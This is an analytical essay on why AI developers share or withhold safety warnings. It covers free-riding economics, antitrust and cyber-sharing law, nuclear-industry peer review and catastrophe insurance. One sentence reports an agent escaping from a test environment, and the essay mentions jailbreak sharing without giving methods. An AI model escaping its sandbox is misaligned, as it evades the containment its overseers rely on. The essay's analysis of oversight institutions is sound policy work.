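Suppose a developer finds a flaw that also affects its five rivals. A warning would benefit each rival by 3 units but harm the sender by 1, through embarrassment, legal risk and lost advantage. The group would gain 14 units overall, but the sender would be worse off unless it expected useful warnings in return. The Forum's brief warns that sharing soon loses its value if companies fear penalties, liability or competitive harm, and that they will share less if a warning can trigger a legal duty to report an incident.

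Economists studied the same problem in computer security after the American government encouraged industries to set up centres for sharing warnings. In 2003, Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn published a model in which shared information partly replaces a firm's own spending. For example, two firms might each spend 6 units on security alone. If each gets half the benefit of the other's spending, each needs to spend only 4, because 4 + ½ × 4 = 6. Both stay as secure as before while spending a third less. In the full model, sharing can also raise or lower security.

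Now suppose that sending information costs a firm 0.5. The table shows one firm's total cost, assuming that each firm spends whatever it still needs to reach 6:

| | Rival shares | Rival withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Firm shares | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Firm withholds | 3 | 6 |

The firm does better to withhold whether or not its rival shares. But if both withhold, each pays 6, compared with 4.5 if both share. Gordon and his colleagues concluded that firms need some added incentive to share to prevent this free riding.

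Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose found in 2005 that sharing security information can instead lead firms to spend more on security. The two firms in their model sell competing products to customers who value security. When one firm becomes more secure, it can charge more, which lets its rival charge more too. The rival then earns more on each sale, so it has more reason to attract customers by improving its own security.

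Suppose a security project costs 5 and would attract ten customers. At a profit of 0.4 each, the project earns 4, so the firm rejects it. If sharing has raised the profit per customer to 0.6, the project earns 6 and the firm goes ahead. Gal-Or and Ghose also found that sharing is worth more when the products are closer substitutes, although one might expect close competitors to gain least from helping each other.

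The better model for AI probably depends on the threat. A business might leave a developer that let someone steal its files, so Gal-Or and Ghose's model fits data theft. But few customers choose a chatbot because it refuses to help a stranger make a weapon, and most victims of such a weapon would not be customers. For that kind of threat, shared warnings are more likely to replace a developer's own spending, and the developer already has too little reason to spend. No public figures show how members' security budgets have changed since the agreement.

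Unlike the two firms in the table, six companies that deal with each other regularly can stop helping a member that never contributes. But they may struggle to tell whether a member that sends no warnings is withholding them or has none to send.

### Do firms share more about outsiders?

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another developer's model outputs, against that developer's terms of service. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter and covered three of the Forum's six members. The Forum's published categories do not mention copying, though some cases could count as unauthorised access.

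The report is plausible because the members have good reasons to share this information. A developer has little reason to be embarrassed when someone copies its model, since it is the victim. OpenAI said publicly in January 2025 that it had seen signs of copying by the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

A developer that warns its rivals about a threat can also benefit. Suppose a copier could use the answers of any of three similar models to build a product that would take sales from one of the developers. If only that developer blocks the copier, the copier can use another model, and the developer still loses the sales. If a warning leads all three to block the copier, the developer avoids the loss. This resembles Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule, in which the weakest contribution determines everyone's protection. A developer that warns others about a flaw it has already fixed in its own model gains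 little from their repairs, unless an accident at a rival would damage the whole industry.

Companies are therefore likely to share information about a common adversary more readily than about their own failures, but there is little evidence for this. The Forum's members have exchanged jailbreaks, which are weaknesses in their own products, but admitting to one is only mildly embarrassing because every major developer has had them and outsiders find many of them first. A company would have more to lose by revealing that its staff had skipped a safety test. OpenAI did disclose that an agent had escaped from a test environment, but it told the public, while arguing for limits on all developers.

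Sharing information about copying also makes the Forum's purpose less clear. A copied model may lack the original's safeguards, so copying is a safety problem, but stopping it also protects the members' sales.

### Competition law and a law that keeps expiring

American antitrust law allows rivals to exchange technical warnings but forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The Forum's members can probably tell each other about an account that seems to be copying their models if each decides for itself how to respond. If they agreed to refuse the same customer, a court might treat this as an illegal boycott. Exchanging prices or release plans would also be risky.

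The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies firmer protection. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains that the law shields them from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the federal government or each other. The law would probably cover a warning about an attempt to break into a developer's computers. It is much less likely to cover a finding that a model can provide too much information about biological weapons, because that isn't a cyberattack.

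Michael Daniel, who leads a group of companies that share cyber threat information, told Roll Call that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need. He would still like Congress to add terms for newer problems such as distillation.

The law's original ten-year term ended in September 2025. Bureaucracy Times (2026) counted two lapses by late November 2026 in *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that the latest short extension, part of a temporary funding bill, lasts until 11 December.

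A longer renewal has support in both parties. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House's annual defence bill would extend the law for ten years but the Senate's version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, wants any long renewal to include limits on the government's dealings with social media companies. According to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), the June draft of the Great American AI Act would also have extended the law, through fiscal 2035.

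Daniel has not seen "too much change" in sharing since the original term ended, but he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. If he is right, a lapse would matter more to the companies the Forum hopes to add than to its six members, which already have contracts and lawyers in place.

Congress has also considered an antitrust exemption specifically for AI developers that share threat information. Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bill in July 2026 that would create a narrow exemption, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported an attempt to attach an exemption to the defence bill that September.

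AI companies have asked for a much broader exemption that would let them slow development together. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports the government's hostile response, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a "ruse". The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp is more open to private safety standards. In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026), he doubts that enforcement after harm occurs is enough, because so many other industries have bodies that write standards in advance.

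The case for the narrow exemption is much stronger on competition grounds. A warning usually lowers a rival's costs and leaves it free to release products when it likes. An agreement to slow down limits what customers can buy, the kind of harm antitrust law exists to prevent. Safety might justify that harm, but someone other than the companies would have to judge whether it did.

### Three Mile Island and the power companies

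In 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators noticed in time. Eighteen months later, on 28 March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the problem, and the reactor partly melted down. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors had urged it to send its customers clearer instructions, but those instructions had not reached Three Mile Island.

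American power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations before the end of the year. It circulates reports on mishaps and regularly sends inspectors, some borrowed from other power companies, to grade every plant. The industry's chief executives learn one another's grades. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other*, because another serious accident at one plant could have turned the public and the government against them all.

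The companies also share financial risks, which gives each a direct financial interest in the others' safety. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that they own, covers damage to plants and the cost of replacing lost power. It requires its members to belong to the institute and considers their grades when it sets premiums. Under a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, every operator must contribute if an accident harms the public and the damages exceed the responsible operator's own insurance. Each operator's contribution can exceed $150 million per reactor.

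The institute has kept its plant grades confidential, much as the Forum does with its warnings. In 1992, a federal appeals court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants, withhold reports that the institute had given it voluntarily. But the public could still read the commission's own inspection reports.

Peer pressure was not always enough. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987, the commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then pressed the owner's board for new leadership, and the company's top executives left. Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer over the next two decades. The institute was only partly responsible for this, because the commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island.

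### Could an insurer do this for AI?

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurance could play a similar part in frontier AI. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, wants one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, to cover a few major developers against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. The insurer could inspect the developers, fund safety research and charge careless developers more. Trout does not expect this to happen without a law that requires developers to buy insurance and bars each from using an insurer it alone owns.

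Part of the argument is that a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. A precaution that costs $200 million a year would halve that chance and prevent $500 million of expected harm. But it would reduce the developer's own expected loss by only $50 million, so the developer would not take it.

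Insurance could change the decision if the insurer noticed the precaution and cut the premium to match. But a policy that paid up to $200 billion would have a fair premium of $200 million, and halving the risk would save only $100 million. Even with the $50 million saved on the developer's own exposure, the total would be less than the cost of the precaution. The policy would have to pay more than $300 billion before the precaution was worthwhile, while the whole American nuclear liability pool can provide about $16 billion. This part of the argument applies less to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, which could pay for much larger accidents themselves.

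Insurance can also make companies less careful, because somebody else pays for part of the damage. Trout accepts that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts more than offset this effect, known as moral hazard. Insurers have enforced safety codes and funded research in some industries. In others, they have charged too little to win customers, or encouraged box-ticking. A single insurer would have no rivals to undercut. In a mutual owned by the developers, each would pay for the others' accidents, but they might also agree to set lenient rules for themselves.

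The nuclear comparison holds better in some respects than in others:

| | American nuclear power after 1979 | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | Several dozen power companies | Six Forum members and some outsiders, including Chinese developers |
| Common technology | Nearly all water-cooled reactors from four manufacturers | Broadly similar models that change within months |
| Competition | Mostly separate regional monopolies | Direct competition for customers |
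| Licensing | A regulator could close a plant | No federal licence to develop a model |
| Measurable losses | Shutdowns, radiation doses and lost power | Some data on thefts and outages, but no record of catastrophes |

A small group can watch its members closely but has few members to share a large loss. If six developers each paid $1 billion a year, they would need fifty years to collect $300 billion, not counting investment returns. They could instead promise to pay after an accident, as reactor operators do, but one flaw might affect several developers' models and leave them short of money at the same time.

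The most serious difference from the nuclear industry is that AI developers compete for customers. A power company lost no customers by helping another run its reactor well, while an AI developer may gain customers when a rival fails in public. Developers would still share some of the blame if an accident led governments to restrict them all, but the threat of restrictions is weaker while no American regulator can withdraw a licence.

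The companies have begun to plan a stronger body of their own. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working on this with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the body would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but the White House order that would have provided it stalled. They have not said what the body could do to a member that broke its rules, whereas a regulator and an insurer gave the nuclear institute's criticism force.

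An AI insurer would also have trouble setting premiums. Nuclear insurers had few disasters to study, but they could count the smaller failures that often come before a disaster. AI developers could count thefts, outages and successful jailbreaks, though nobody yet knows how well these predict a catastrophe.

An insurer could start by covering losses for which records exist, such as the theft of customers' data, and require policyholders to exchange warnings. Cheaper cover would then give developers a selective incentive to contribute to the Forum. This arrangement would do little about the catastrophes that Trout wants a mandate to cover, because the insurer could learn little from ordinary losses about how much to charge for catastrophe cover.
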